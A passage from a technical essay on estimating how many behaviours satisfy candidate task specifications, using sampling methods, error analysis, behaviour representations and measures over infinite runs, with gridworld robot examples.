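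Approximate methods can therefore do somewhat more than exact ones. Neither result shows how these programs would perform on task specifications, whose formulas repeat the same conditions at every step. Inferring a task also requires many counts. The 172 sizes in the gridworld search would have taken more than 14 hours to compute at five minutes each.

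## Estimating size by sampling, and what errors do to the inference

When every exact count takes minutes, a learner can run the robot at random many times and see how often it follows the rule. This method, plain Monte Carlo, needs only a simulator and a way to check finished behaviours, so it works even when an automaton would be too large to build. The simulator draws behaviours from a base measure, a weighting of all behaviours fixed before anyone considers a task. If m of N draws satisfy the rule, m/N estimates the share of behaviours that satisfy it under that weighting. When the base measure comes from uniformly random actions, this share is the random-satisfaction probability.

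### How many draws it takes

Let p be the true share. The estimate m/N has variance p(1 − p)/N, and dividing its standard deviation by p gives the typical relative error:

ε = √((1 − p)/(pN)), so N = (1 − p)/(p · ε²).

For the four-step robot, a 10% error takes 25 draws for "reach a charger" and 440 for "both". At twenty steps "both" takes about 330,000 draws, and at forty steps about 1.1 billion. A share of one in a million takes

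(1 − 0.000001)/(0.000001 × 0.1²) ≈ 100 million.

Even then, about a third of estimates miss by more than 10%. Reducing that to one in twenty takes nearly four times as many draws.

The formula also requires p, the number the learner wants to estimate. Paul Dagum, Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Sheldon Ross avoided this problem by drawing until they had a fixed number of hits. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) describes a refinement whose relative error has the same distribution whatever p is. For an error of at most 10% with 99% confidence, it stops after 661 hits, which takes 661/p draws on average, or about 3,600 for "both" at four steps.

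A better stopping rule cannot reduce the number of draws much. Huber (2013) proved in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* that any method with such a guarantee needs a number of draws proportional to 1/(p · ε²) if it observes only hits and misses. For the same accuracy and confidence, his lower bound is about 126/p draws. A method that needs far fewer must use more information than whether each finished behaviour satisfied the rule.

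### When no draw satisfies the rule

In a thousand random runs of the twenty-step robot, there is a 74% chance that none satisfies "both". The estimated share is then zero, which makes the likelihood infinite, so "both" ranks above every candidate that at least one sampled run satisfied. But a single demonstration that satisfies "both" proves that its size is not zero.

If all N samples miss, we can only put an upper bound on p. If p were 3/N, the chance of N misses would be (1 − 3/N)ᴺ, or about 5%, so 3/N is a 95% upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For the thousand robot runs, the limit is 0.3%, ten times the true share.

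The limit is a poor substitute for an estimate because every candidate without a hit gets the same limit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample with no hits cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In the robot's case, using the limit as the size would make the likelihood ten times too low for each demonstration, and so 10¹⁰ times too low after ten. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

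*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from a prior on p and keeping the whole posterior. The choice of prior matters a great deal here because the likelihood of n demonstrations becomes an average of 1/pⁿ over the possible values of p. After N misses, a uniform prior makes that average infinite, even for one demonstration. Requiring at least one satisfying behaviour makes the average finite, but with two or more demonstrations the smallest permitted sizes dominate it. The prior therefore has to contain real information about how small the set of satisfying behaviours could be.

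Another solution is to estimate ln p directly, since that is what the log-likelihood uses. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, draw until the first hit. If it comes on draw K, their estimate is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if K is 1. A first hit on the fifth draw gives −2.08, compared with a true value of −1.69 for "both" at four steps. The estimate is always finite, it averages to exactly ln p over many repetitions, and its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28. No method with a fixed number of draws is free of bias in this way. But waiting for one hit still takes 1/p draws on average, so strict rules remain expensive.

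### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws behaviours from a distribution q chosen to produce more hits than the base measure u. It corrects for the change by counting each hit ξ as u(ξ)/q(ξ) instead of 1. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives every satisfying behaviour a nonzero probability.

For the specification "avoid lava" at twenty steps, if the sampling distribution q never picks lava and chooses evenly between plain tiles and chargers, every draw satisfies the specification and has weight (2/3)²⁰. This weight equals the share of all behaviours that satisfy the specification, so one draw is enough to estimate it exactly.

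Now suppose q picks a charger 90% of the time and a plain tile 10% of the time. Every draw is still a hit, but a typical draw has 18 chargers, whereas most lava-free behaviours have around ten. In about two of every three samples of 1,000 draws, no draw has fewer than 13 chargers, and in those samples the estimate averages only 13% of the true size. This error can't be detected from the hit rate.

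*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of the estimate into two parts, one from scarce hits and one from uneven weights among the hits. In the charger-heavy example, the first part is zero and the second causes all the error. The ideal q is the base measure restricted to the satisfying behaviours. Sampling from it gives an estimate with no variance, but every weight then equals p, so using it requires already knowing p.

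Yang and colleagues approximate this ideal by training an altered copy of a language model to produce the rare event more often. In some of their events, three given words must appear in order within a short text, which resembles the task "visit A, then B, then C". For one such event, with a probability of about 1.25 in a million, they needed 1,152 draws, where plain sampling would need 2.4 million. For a similar event with the words in any order, they needed 4,096 draws instead of about 800,000.

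Once training was counted, the savings fell from about 2,090-fold to 35-fold for the ordered event, and from 196-fold to 11-fold for the other. For the most common events, training outweighed the savings. These comparisons also required only that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, which is too loose for most comparisons between specifications.

### Splitting

Splitting keeps the base measure but divides a rare event into nested stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has been reached. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with neutrons entering a shield. Few get all the way through, but many of those that reach one depth also reach the next. The chance of getting through is the product of the chances of passing from each depth to the next.

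For a robot avoiding lava over twenty steps, the stages could end at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. We start 1,000 runs and keep those that have avoided lava after five steps, about 132 of them. We then start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen survivors, and do the same after each later stage. If 128, 137, 130 and 134 runs survive the four stages, the estimate is

0.128 × 0.137 × 0.130 × 0.134 ≈ 0.000305,

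and the true share is 0.000301. This takes 20,000 simulated steps, the same as 1,000 complete runs. The typical error is 16%, compared with 182% for plain sampling. Splitting after every step reduces it to 10% for the same 20,000 steps.

Jegourel and colleagues applied splitting to temporal-logic rules in three systems, where each rule had a probability near one in a million of being satisfied. In one system, 150 philosophers share forks, and the rule is that a particular philosopher eats within 30 steps. On a single processor thread, the most precise version of splitting took 5 to 15 seconds per estimate. They calculated that plain sampling would have taken 2.3 to 30 hours to be as precise. The estimates' standard deviations ranged from roughly 5% to 40% of the probability.

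Splitting requires a score for how close an unfinished behaviour is to satisfying the rule. For "visit A, then B, then C", a natural score is the number of places visited in order. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) uses a similar chain of temporal properties, each implying the one before. Other rules have no obvious stages. In a model with ten interacting counters, Jegourel and colleagues found that evenly spaced levels failed unless the last two were close together, and they chose the final levels by trial and error. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives scores automatically, including for events that depend on timers.

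With a bad score, the estimates can be right on average but individually useless. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a relative of splitting to estimate how often a small language model continues a story in a toxic way, which is about once in 80,000 attempts. When they grouped unfinished stories at random, 91% of runs returned zero, so a specification search that used this grouping would usually divide by zero. When they grouped the stories first by the model's internal representations and later by a toxicity score, the best version returned zero in 3% of runs.

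### Why counting and sampling go together

If all behaviours have equal weight, the ideal q for importance sampling draws uniformly from the satisfying set. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that, for the large class of self-reducible problems, drawing almost uniformly from the set of solutions is about as hard as estimating its size. A problem is self-reducible if its solutions can be built from solutions to smaller problems of the same kind. The robot's task is self-reducible because fixing the first tile leaves a similar task with one fewer step.

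We can use the counts to sample a satisfying behaviour one tile at a time, picking each tile with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the behaviour from there. The FPRAS for automata does much the same, but works backwards from the last tile. Of the 15 four-step behaviours that satisfy "both", eight start on a charger and seven on a plain tile, so we start on a charger with probability 8/15.

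To get from sampling to counting, we draw many satisfying behaviours and find that about 8/15 of them start on a charger. We then draw only from those and find that half have a charger second, and so on. The product

8/15 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/15

is the probability of drawing the behaviour with four chargers. Since all satisfying behaviours are equally likely, there must be 15 of them. *Counting with the quantum alternating operator ansatz* (2025) uses this method for Boolean formulas, estimating the conditional probability of one variable at a time. *Generating graphs randomly* (2022) explains how it can count the ways to pair up connected points in a network, by removing connections one by one.

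None of the fractions is very small, because we can always fix the most common tile, which at least a third of the remaining behaviours share. For "both", a 10% error takes about 40,000 draws at twenty steps and 160,000 at forty, where plain sampling would need 1.1 billion. However, each draw has to come from an almost uniform sampler, which may be hard to build. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) states the general theorem that a self-reducible problem has an FPRAS if and only if it has an efficient almost-uniform sampler.

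Human demonstrations can't replace a uniform sampler. The people who set the dinner table nearly always put the fork down before the spoon. If only half of the permitted orders do so, treating the demonstrations as uniform draws would, at that step alone, make the estimated size almost 50% too small.

### How size errors reach the posterior

The likelihood of n demonstrations is (1/|φ|)ⁿ, so an error in the estimated size compounds with each demonstration. If the estimate is too small by a factor of f, the likelihood is too large by a factor of fⁿ. ApproxMC's usual tolerance allows f = 1.8, which would make the likelihood of ten demonstrations 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 times too large.

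When two candidates have errors in opposite directions, the odds between them can be wrong by a factor of 357², or about 127,000. With exact sizes of 15 and 16, ten demonstrations favour "both" over "avoid lava" by 1.9 to 1. Estimates within the tolerance could change those odds to 67,000 to 1 in favour of "avoid lava". The same tolerance matters little when the sizes are far apart. At twenty steps, "reach a charger" is over 3,000 times as large as "both", so each demonstration still favours "both" by 1,000 to 1 even with the worst pair of errors.

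To keep the likelihood within a factor F of its true value, f can be at most F^(1/n), so the relative error ε can be at most about (ln F)/n. For F = 2, that is 7% with ten demonstrations and 0.7% with a hundred. The number of draws needed grows as 1/ε², and therefore as n². For "both" at twenty steps, the number rises from about 700,000 with ten demonstrations to 70 million with a hundred.

Occasional failures by the demonstrator change this only slightly. In the likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, each satisfying demonstration multiplies the error by f, and each violation offsets a little of it. When nine of ten demonstrations satisfy "both" at four steps, a small error factor f grows to about f^8.8, compared with f^10 when all ten satisfy it.

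The same size estimate enters the likelihood for every demonstration, so adding demonstrations does not average out its error. In the problems that van Opheusden and colleagues study, each observation gets its own independent estimate, so the total error grows only as √n. A learner could do the same by estimating the size afresh for each demonstration, but this takes n times as many draws, and pooling those draws into one estimate would reduce the error just as much.

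### Picking the luckiest estimate

Errors do more damage when a learner keeps the best of many candidates. Suppose 1,000 rules have the same true size and all fit ten demonstrations, and the learner estimates each size independently, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 10%. The learner picks the rule with the smallest estimate, which is usually about 3.2 standard deviations, or 32%, too low. Over ten demonstrations, that error gives the rule an advantage of about 47 to 1 over a rule whose size is estimated correctly.

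Suppose one rule is correct and the other 999 are each 20% larger. With exact sizes, the correct rule would rank first, ahead of each of the others by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. If the estimates have normally distributed errors of 10%, the correct rule ranks first only about 4% of the time. With errors of 1%, it almost always ranks first.

Sampling luck favours strict rules most, because for a fixed number of draws the relative error grows as p, the probability that a draw satisfies the rule, shrinks. An estimator that is often too low is therefore especially dangerous for strict rules, even if it is right on average. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the ranking of estimators depended on how serious each kind of error was assumed to be.

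Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend re-estimating the winning rule's score with fresh draws, because the search chose that rule partly for the errors in its first estimate. This corrects the winner's score but doesn't recover a better rule that the search rejected, so a specification search should re-estimate the scores of all the leading candidates, or count their satisfying behaviours exactly.

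Testing all the candidates on the same random behaviours also prevents a subset from being estimated as larger than the set that contains it. With 440 separate draws for each candidate, the estimate for "both" at four steps is larger than the estimate for "avoid lava" about a third of the time, although "both" is a subset of "avoid lava". With shared draws this cannot happen, because every draw that satisfies "both" also satisfies "avoid lava".

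## What counts as one behaviour

Even an exact count depends on how much detail each behaviour includes. The robot has 81 four-step behaviours because we record only whether each tile is a charger, lava or plain. Recording the same runs differently can change every rule's size, and even which of two rules is smaller.

### Adding detail

Suppose the robot also has a lamp that can be on or off at each step, whatever the tile, and no candidate rule mentions it. Each old behaviour becomes 2⁴ = 16 new ones. The total rises from 81 to 1,296, "avoid lava" from 16 to 256, and "reach a charger" from 65 to 1,040. Every size grows by the same factor, so the fractions are still 20% and 80%, and the odds between rules do not change.

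Recording the floor material of plain tiles has a different effect, because it splits only one kind of tile into several. With k kinds of plain tile, (k + 1)⁴ behaviours avoid lava and (k + 2)⁴ − (k + 1)⁴ reach a charger.

| Kinds of plain tile | All behaviours | Avoid lava | Reach a charger | Odds per demonstration for "avoid lava" over "reach a charger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 16 | 65 | 4.1 |
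| 2 | 256 | 81 | 175 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 625 | 256 | 369 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 625 | 671 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2,401 | 1,296 | 1,105 | 0.85 |

Three demonstrations that satisfy both rules favour "avoid lava" by 67 to 1 if there is one kind of plain tile, but "reach a charger" by 1.6 to 1 if there are five. The odds change because a behaviour with four plain tiles splits into 625 new ones, while a behaviour with four chargers does not split. If every behaviour split into the same number, the extra detail would not affect the odds.

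A natural remedy is to use the coarsest description that can still express every candidate rule, but this makes the sizes depend on the list of candidates. Adding the rule "never roll over carpet" would force the learner to divide plain tiles into carpeted and bare ones. That would cut the odds between "avoid lava" and "reach a charger" from 4.1 to 2.2, although neither rule involves carpet.

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller show how hard it is to avoid this kind of dependence. Suppose we know nothing about an object and spread probability evenly over the cases our language can describe. If the only word is "colourful", the probability that the object is colourful is 1/2. If the words are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of them, then seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is 7/8. Halpern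 and Koller prove that a procedure that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answers under every redescription can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically. As a compromise, they decide in advance which redescriptions should make no difference. For the robot, we might decide that floor material should not matter, and give plain tiles a fixed total weight however many kinds there are.

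### Buttons, positions and tiles

Suppose the robot is in a corridor with, from left to right, two plain tiles and then a charger tile. It starts on the middle tile and has three commands, "left", "right" and "wait". If it moves into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. There are nine possible sequences of two commands, but "left, left" and "left, wait" take the robot through the same positions, as do "right, right" and "right, wait". That leaves seven sequences of positions. An observer who records only the kind of tile cannot tell the two plain tiles apart and so sees four different behaviours.

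| What counts as a behaviour | All | Reach a charger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button sequence | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Position sequence | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Tile sequence | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Ten demonstrations that reach the charger favour the rule "reach the charger" over "anything goes" by about 3,300 to 1 if we count button sequences, but only 18 to 1 if we count tile sequences.

The right count depends on what the demonstrator chooses between, which may differ from what the learner sees. Suppose the demonstrator picks uniformly from the button sequences that complete the task, and the learner sees only tiles. Several button sequences may produce the same tile sequence, but the number that do is the same under every rule the tile sequence satisfies, so it cancels when the learner compares rules. The learner should still divide by the number of satisfying button sequences. If the demonstrator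 thinks only about where the robot should go, and doesn't care which button keeps it still, the learner should use the position count instead.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues include actions in their behaviours, so "left, left" and "left, wait" are different. Their measure of size, the random-satisfaction probability, is 4/9 here whichever record the learner keeps, because each tile sequence gets the combined probability of the button sequences that produce it. But the measure depends on the controls. Adding a second "wait" button would lower it to 6/16, or 38%, although the robot could do nothing new. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when several actions have the same effect, an agent can vary its actions without varying the outcomes, so they train agents to seek variety in the next state. A random robot that chose evenly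 among the tiles it could occupy next would reach the charger with probability 4/9 with either set of buttons.

### Behaviours of different lengths

So far all behaviours have had the same length, but demonstrations often vary in length. One option is to pool all behaviours up to some maximum length. With a maximum of four steps, the tile-world robot has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 behaviours, and 81 of them have four steps. At least two thirds of the pool has the maximum length, however high the maximum is, because each extra step triples the number of behaviours. With 256 state-action pairs per step, as on the 64-tile grid, the share is 99.6%.

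The longest behaviours can therefore determine which specification a short demonstration favours. Suppose the robot rolls onto a charger and the demonstration ends after that one step. This is the only one-step behaviour that satisfies either "both" or "reach a charger", so the demonstration should not favour either. If we pool lengths up to four, the sizes are 26 and 90, and the demonstration favours "both" by 3.5 to 1. With lengths up to twenty, it favours "both" by about 2,500 to 1. These odds come entirely from longer behaviours that the demonstrator could have shown but did not, and the maximum length is often arbitrary.

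Without a maximum length, the pool of behaviours is infinite. Transport researchers face this problem when they model how drivers choose routes, because a road network with loops has infinitely many routes between two places. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) notes that the probability of a route depends on which other routes the modeller includes. Recursive models avoid listing routes by assigning a probability to each turn at each junction.

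If the demonstrator chooses a length without regard to the task, the learner needs to compare each demonstration only with behaviours of the same length, because the probability of the length cancels. This fails when the task determines when to stop. If the robot always stops at its first charger, a four-step demonstration is one of eight possibilities under "reach a charger" and the only possibility under "both". The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of "both", compared with 4.3 to 1 for a robot that always takes four steps.

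Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia allow for varying lengths by giving the run a fixed probability of ending at each step. A random robot that stops after each step with probability 1/4 takes four steps on average. It satisfies "reach a charger" with probability 2/3 and "both" with probability 2/9, a ratio of 3 to 1. No maximum length is necessary, because as runs get longer, the probability of each one falls faster than the number of possible runs grows. In this example, 0.3% of runs last more than twenty steps.

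Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool paths of all lengths up to a maximum when they infer rewards from demonstrations. They point out that their model agrees with one that uses uniformly random actions as its baseline when all paths have the same length. When lengths vary, the models differ because random actions give each long path less probability than each short one.

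To speed up the calculation, they pad short runs with an artificial state that a run can never leave. For the robot, this would be a symbol "off", which only another "off" can follow. The pool still contains 120 behaviours, now all four symbols long. Repeating a run's last tile instead would not work, because a one-step run onto a charger would become identical to a run with four chargers, and only 81 behaviours would remain.

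### Reordering independent steps

Some behaviours differ only in the order of steps that do not affect each other. Suppose a robot has two arms working on separate trays, and each move is by the left or right arm. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty moves. If swapping neighbouring moves by different arms makes no difference, only the number of moves by each arm matters, and there are 21 classes of equivalent behaviours.

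de Colnet, Meel and Mathur, in *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages*, study how to count such classes, which they call traces. The problem is no harder than ordinary counting if the rule accepts either every order in a class or none. Exactly one sequence in each class comes first alphabetically, and a finite automaton can recognise these sequences. Combining it with the rule's automaton leaves one sequence per class to count.

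Other rules accept some orders in a class and reject others, for example by limiting how often the robot switches between arms. A class then counts if the rule accepts at least one of its sequences, even if it rejects the alphabetically first one. De Colnet and colleagues prove that counting classes is #P-hard in general, even when the rule is a DFA, although counting a DFA's individual sequences is easy.

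Their proof starts from another #P-hard problem, counting the assignments of true-or-false variables that meet at least one condition in a list, where each condition fixes some of the variables. They build a DFA that reads a row of a's containing a single b, followed by an assignment. The position of the b determines which condition the DFA checks, so an assignment that meets three conditions appears in three accepted sequences. Since a and b can swap places, all three belong to one class, and the number of classes equals the number of assignments that meet at least one condition. The position of the b has the same effect as an NFA's choice of run.

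An FPRAS still exists, but estimating the number of classes from a uniform sample of sequences works poorly because classes with more sequences are drawn more often. In the paper's example, a rule accepts abcabc, aabbcc and aaaaaa, and any two different letters can swap places. The first two sequences form one class and the third forms another. A uniform draw picks the larger class two thirds of the time, although each class should have probability one half. In the two-arm example, the class with ten moves by each arm has 184,756 sequences, while the class with only left-arm moves has one and would come up about once in a million draws.

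Keeping one representative per class helps, but classes can merge as behaviours grow. If actions a and b are independent, a behaviour that starts with a is not equivalent to one that starts with b after one step, but a followed by b is equivalent to b followed by a. The algorithm needs larger samples to allow for this. Its running time includes a factor that is polynomial in n^ω, where n is the number of steps and ω is the largest number of actions that are all independent of one another. ω is 2 for two arms and 8 for eight pieces of tableware that can be placed in any order. With eight steps, n^ω for the tableware is 8⁸, or about 17 million.

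Treating orders as equivalent can also hide the rule a learner is trying to find. If all 40,320 orders of those eight pieces are equivalent, "any order" and "fork before spoon" each cover exactly one class, so size gives the learner no reason to prefer the stricter rule. This avoids the surplus rule that appeared in the dinner-table experiment if the demonstrator places the fork before the spoon only out of habit, but it also means that size doesn't help the learner find a real requirement to do so.

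### Near-duplicates

Behaviours can also be similar without being equivalent. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) examines how similar behaviours affect the Boltzmann model, in which people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If all acceptable trajectories have the same reward, the model is strong sampling. With one good route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding two more routes on the right, almost the same as the one already there, lowers the probability of going left to 1/4, although the person still faces essentially the same choice.

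Their correction, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ρ(ξ), where ρ(ξ) = Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

R is the reward, s measures the similarity of two trajectories' features, and the sum is over all trajectories ξ′ (an integral in a continuous space). If the three routes on the right count as identical, each has ρ = 3 and a third of the weight, so the probability of going left returns to 1/2.

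For a yes-or-no rule, the corresponding size is the sum of 1/ρ(ξ) over the satisfying behaviours. For the robot with five kinds of plain tile, the similarity of two behaviours can be defined as a product over steps, where each step contributes a factor of 1 if the tiles are the same, 1/2 if they are different kinds of plain tile, and 0 otherwise. Each plain tile then contributes a factor of 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3 to ρ, so the five kinds together count as 5/3 of a kind. The sizes become about 51 for "avoid lava" and 130 for "reach a charger", which reverses their order when every behaviour counts as one. If the similarity between different kinds of plain tile is 1 instead, the sizes return to 16 and 65.

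Bobu and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online, who chose routes around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. When another group saw three good routes on the right, 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, only 37 people saw the extra routes, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points.

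The correction improves inference only if demonstrators behave this way. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations each from LESS and the Boltzmann model, the model that had generated the demonstrations recovered the true reward better.

Twelve people also guided a robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers could not sum over every possible trajectory, so they used random samples and checked whether different samples led to the same conclusions. With one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. When the researchers combined all twelve people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. Nobody knew the true rewards, so these tests do not show which model was more accurate.

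LESS also requires someone to choose which features define similarity and what bandwidth to use. The bandwidth sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically by maximising the likelihood of the sampled trajectories under the estimated density. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks. Maximising the likelihood would therefore drive the bandwidth to zero, and the correction would vanish. Leaving each trajectory out of its own density estimate avoids this.

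*Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) reduces the weight of routes that share roads, using a correction from transport research that needs no bandwidth. Each stretch of a route contributes its fraction of the route's length, divided by the number of available routes that use it, and the route's weight is the sum of these contributions. If three equally long routes share their first half, each has weight 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 = 2/3. A fourth route that shares no roads with them has weight 1, so if all four are equally attractive, its probability of being chosen is 1/3, compared with 1/4 without the correction. However, the correction treats two parallel streets a few metres apart as completely different.

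Near-duplicates also distort the rewards a program learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, a common way to train language models. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Adding copies of one answer changes the mix of opponents, which can change the rewards of uncopied answers. They prove that giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours limits this effect.

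## Infinite behaviours measured as a fraction of the whole

Many tasks have no last step. A patrol robot, for example, has to avoid lava and keep returning to a charger for as long as it runs. Counting cannot compare these two rules, because infinitely many behaviours satisfy each one, and we can pair the two sets of behaviours one to one.

The fraction of behaviours that satisfy a rule can still make sense when their count does not. Suppose the tile at each step is a charger, lava or plain with probability 1/3 each. The rule ¬lava U charger allows lava only after the robot has reached a charger. The first tile that isn't plain decides whether an endless run satisfies this rule, and that tile is equally likely to be a charger or lava, so the probability is 1/2. The four-step fraction, 40 behaviours out of 81, was already close to this value.

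### Behaviours as numbers between 0 and 1

Íncer Romeo and colleagues make this precise by turning each behaviour into a binary number between 0 and 1. For a single statement a, each digit after the point is 1 if a is true at that step and 0 if it is false. A behaviour that starts true, false, true, true becomes a number that starts 0.1011. A rule becomes a set of these numbers, and its size is the total length of that set.

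The rule "a at the first step" covers the numbers from 1/2 to 1, so its size is 1/2. The rule "a at the second step" covers 1/4 to 1/2 and 3/4 to 1, so its size is also 1/2. The two sets overlap between 3/4 and 1, so the rule "a at both steps" has size 1/4. If there are several statements, the digits for all of them at the first step come first, then those for the second step, and so on. For a rule about a fixed number of steps, the size equals the share of satisfying assignments that a model counter would find.

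Some pairs of behaviours share a number. For example, "true once, then never again" is 0.1000… in binary and "false once, then true for ever" is 0.0111…, and both equal 1/2. This doesn't affect the measurement, because it happens only at fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and the set of all such fractions has length zero.

The lengths are the probabilities we would get by flipping a fair coin for each digit. For a rule "p until q", where p and q share no variables and each refers to a single step, they lead to a short formula. Let f and g be the shares of p and q, and let x be the size of the whole rule. Either q holds at once, or p holds without q and the robot faces the same task again one step later:

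x = g + (1 − g) · f · x, so x = g / (1 − f · (1 − g)).

For "a until b" with even odds, x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3. The shares for fixed numbers of steps approached this same limit. The formula does not apply to ¬lava U charger, because a charger tile is never lava, so the two parts are not independent. Using the formula anyway, with f = 2/3 and g = 1/3, would give 3/5 instead of the correct 1/2.

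### The collapse to 0 and 1

"Eventually reach a charger" is the same rule as "*true* until charger". Because *true* always holds, f = 1 and the formula becomes g/g, so the rule's size is 1 for every g above zero. "Never touch lava" is the negation of "eventually touch lava", so its size is 0.

We can see this on the number line by writing each of the robot's behaviours as a base-three number between 0 and 1, with the digit 0 for plain, 1 for lava and 2 for a charger. Forbidding lava at the first step removes the middle third of the interval, and forbidding it at the second removes the middle third of each remaining piece. After n steps, a length of (2/3)ⁿ remains. The limit is the Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but zero length.

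"Never touch lava" still has size zero if the odds of lava are changed to any other fixed value above zero. If lava came up once in a million steps, a random robot would have a 0.005% chance of avoiding it for ten million steps, and that chance keeps falling as the run gets longer. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also allow a weighting function that makes some parts of the line count for more than others, but a set of length zero has size zero under every such function. The size can be above zero only if the odds of lava shrink as the run goes on. If they were 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the size would be 1/2, but a robot that becomes steadily more careful around lava is an odd baseline for judging a rule about lava.

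*The Density of Linear-time Properties* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2017) classifies common rules by size. Let ψ be a condition on a fixed number of steps that is neither always true nor always false. "Always ψ" and "from some point on, always ψ" have size 0, while "eventually ψ" and "ψ infinitely often" have size 1. Only ψ by itself, checked once at the start, has a size strictly between 0 and 1.

A random run through the rule's automaton eventually enters a group of states it cannot leave, and then visits every state in that group infinitely often. The size of the rule is the probability that this final group is accepting. The automaton for "never touch lava" has only one such group, the state "failed". The automaton for ¬lava U charger has two, "succeeded" and "failed", and a random run is equally likely to end in either.

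On a real map, the groups also depend on the robot's position. If a one-way door led to a room without lava, "never touch lava" would have a positive size, equal to the chance of getting through the door before touching lava.

### What happens to the likelihood

Any single endless behaviour has probability zero under random tiles, but we can still compare two rules by their likelihoods on longer and longer beginnings of a demonstration. If both rules have positive size, the ratio of these likelihoods converges to the inverse ratio of the rules' sizes. For a demonstration that starts on a charger, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 in favour of "start on a charger" (size 1/3) over ¬lava U charger (size 1/2).

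The likelihood cannot separate specifications of size 1 that all fit the demonstrations, however many demonstrations there are. For example, "reach a charger", "return to a charger again and again" and *true* all have size 1. Adding a requirement of size 1 to another rule also leaves that rule's size unchanged. "Start on a charger, and return to one again and again" has size 1/3, the same as "start on a charger".

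At size 0 the likelihood 1/|φ| is undefined. "Never touch lava" and "both" each have size 0, so the ratio of their sizes is 0/0. Any rule of size 0 would beat any rule of positive size by infinite odds after one demonstration. The failure-tolerant score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues makes this worse, because it is infinite whenever the random-satisfaction probability is 0 and at least one demonstration satisfies the rule. If all ten patrols avoided lava and only one happened to avoid carpet, "never touch lava" and "never touch carpet" would still tie.

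The distance between two different rules can also be zero. Íncer Romeo and colleagues define this distance as the size of the set of behaviours on which the rules disagree. For the four-step robot, "avoid lava" and "reach a charger" disagree on 51 of 81 behaviours. For infinite behaviours, the distance between "never touch lava" and "stay on lava for ever" is zero.

One remedy is to compare how fast the shares shrink, which is the idea behind entropy and behind the Hausdorff dimension used in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018). Another is to return to counting, using a finite description of each infinite behaviour.

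### Lassos

A lasso is a finite beginning, possibly empty, followed by a loop that repeats for ever. "Plain, lava, then charger and plain alternately for ever" is a lasso of length four, with two steps in the beginning and two in the loop. If a robot has finite memory, its world has finitely many states, and neither involves randomness, the robot always ends up in a loop, so every behaviour it produces is a lasso.

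*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) explains that the beginning of a lasso and one pass through its loop are enough to decide whether it satisfies an LTL formula. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), "always" requires a condition to hold at every listed position, and "again and again" requires it to hold somewhere in the loop.

The number of lassos of a given length is finite. Each of the 81 four-step sequences can loop back to any of its four positions, giving 324 lassos. The rule "Return to a charger again and again" requires a charger in the loop. There are 27, 45, 57 and 65 such lassos with loops of one, two, three and four steps respectively, so 194 of the 324 satisfy the rule. The table gives the results for other rules.

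| Rule | Lassos of length 4 | Share | Share at length 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch lava | 64 | 0.20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| From some point on, stay on chargers | 40 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0 |
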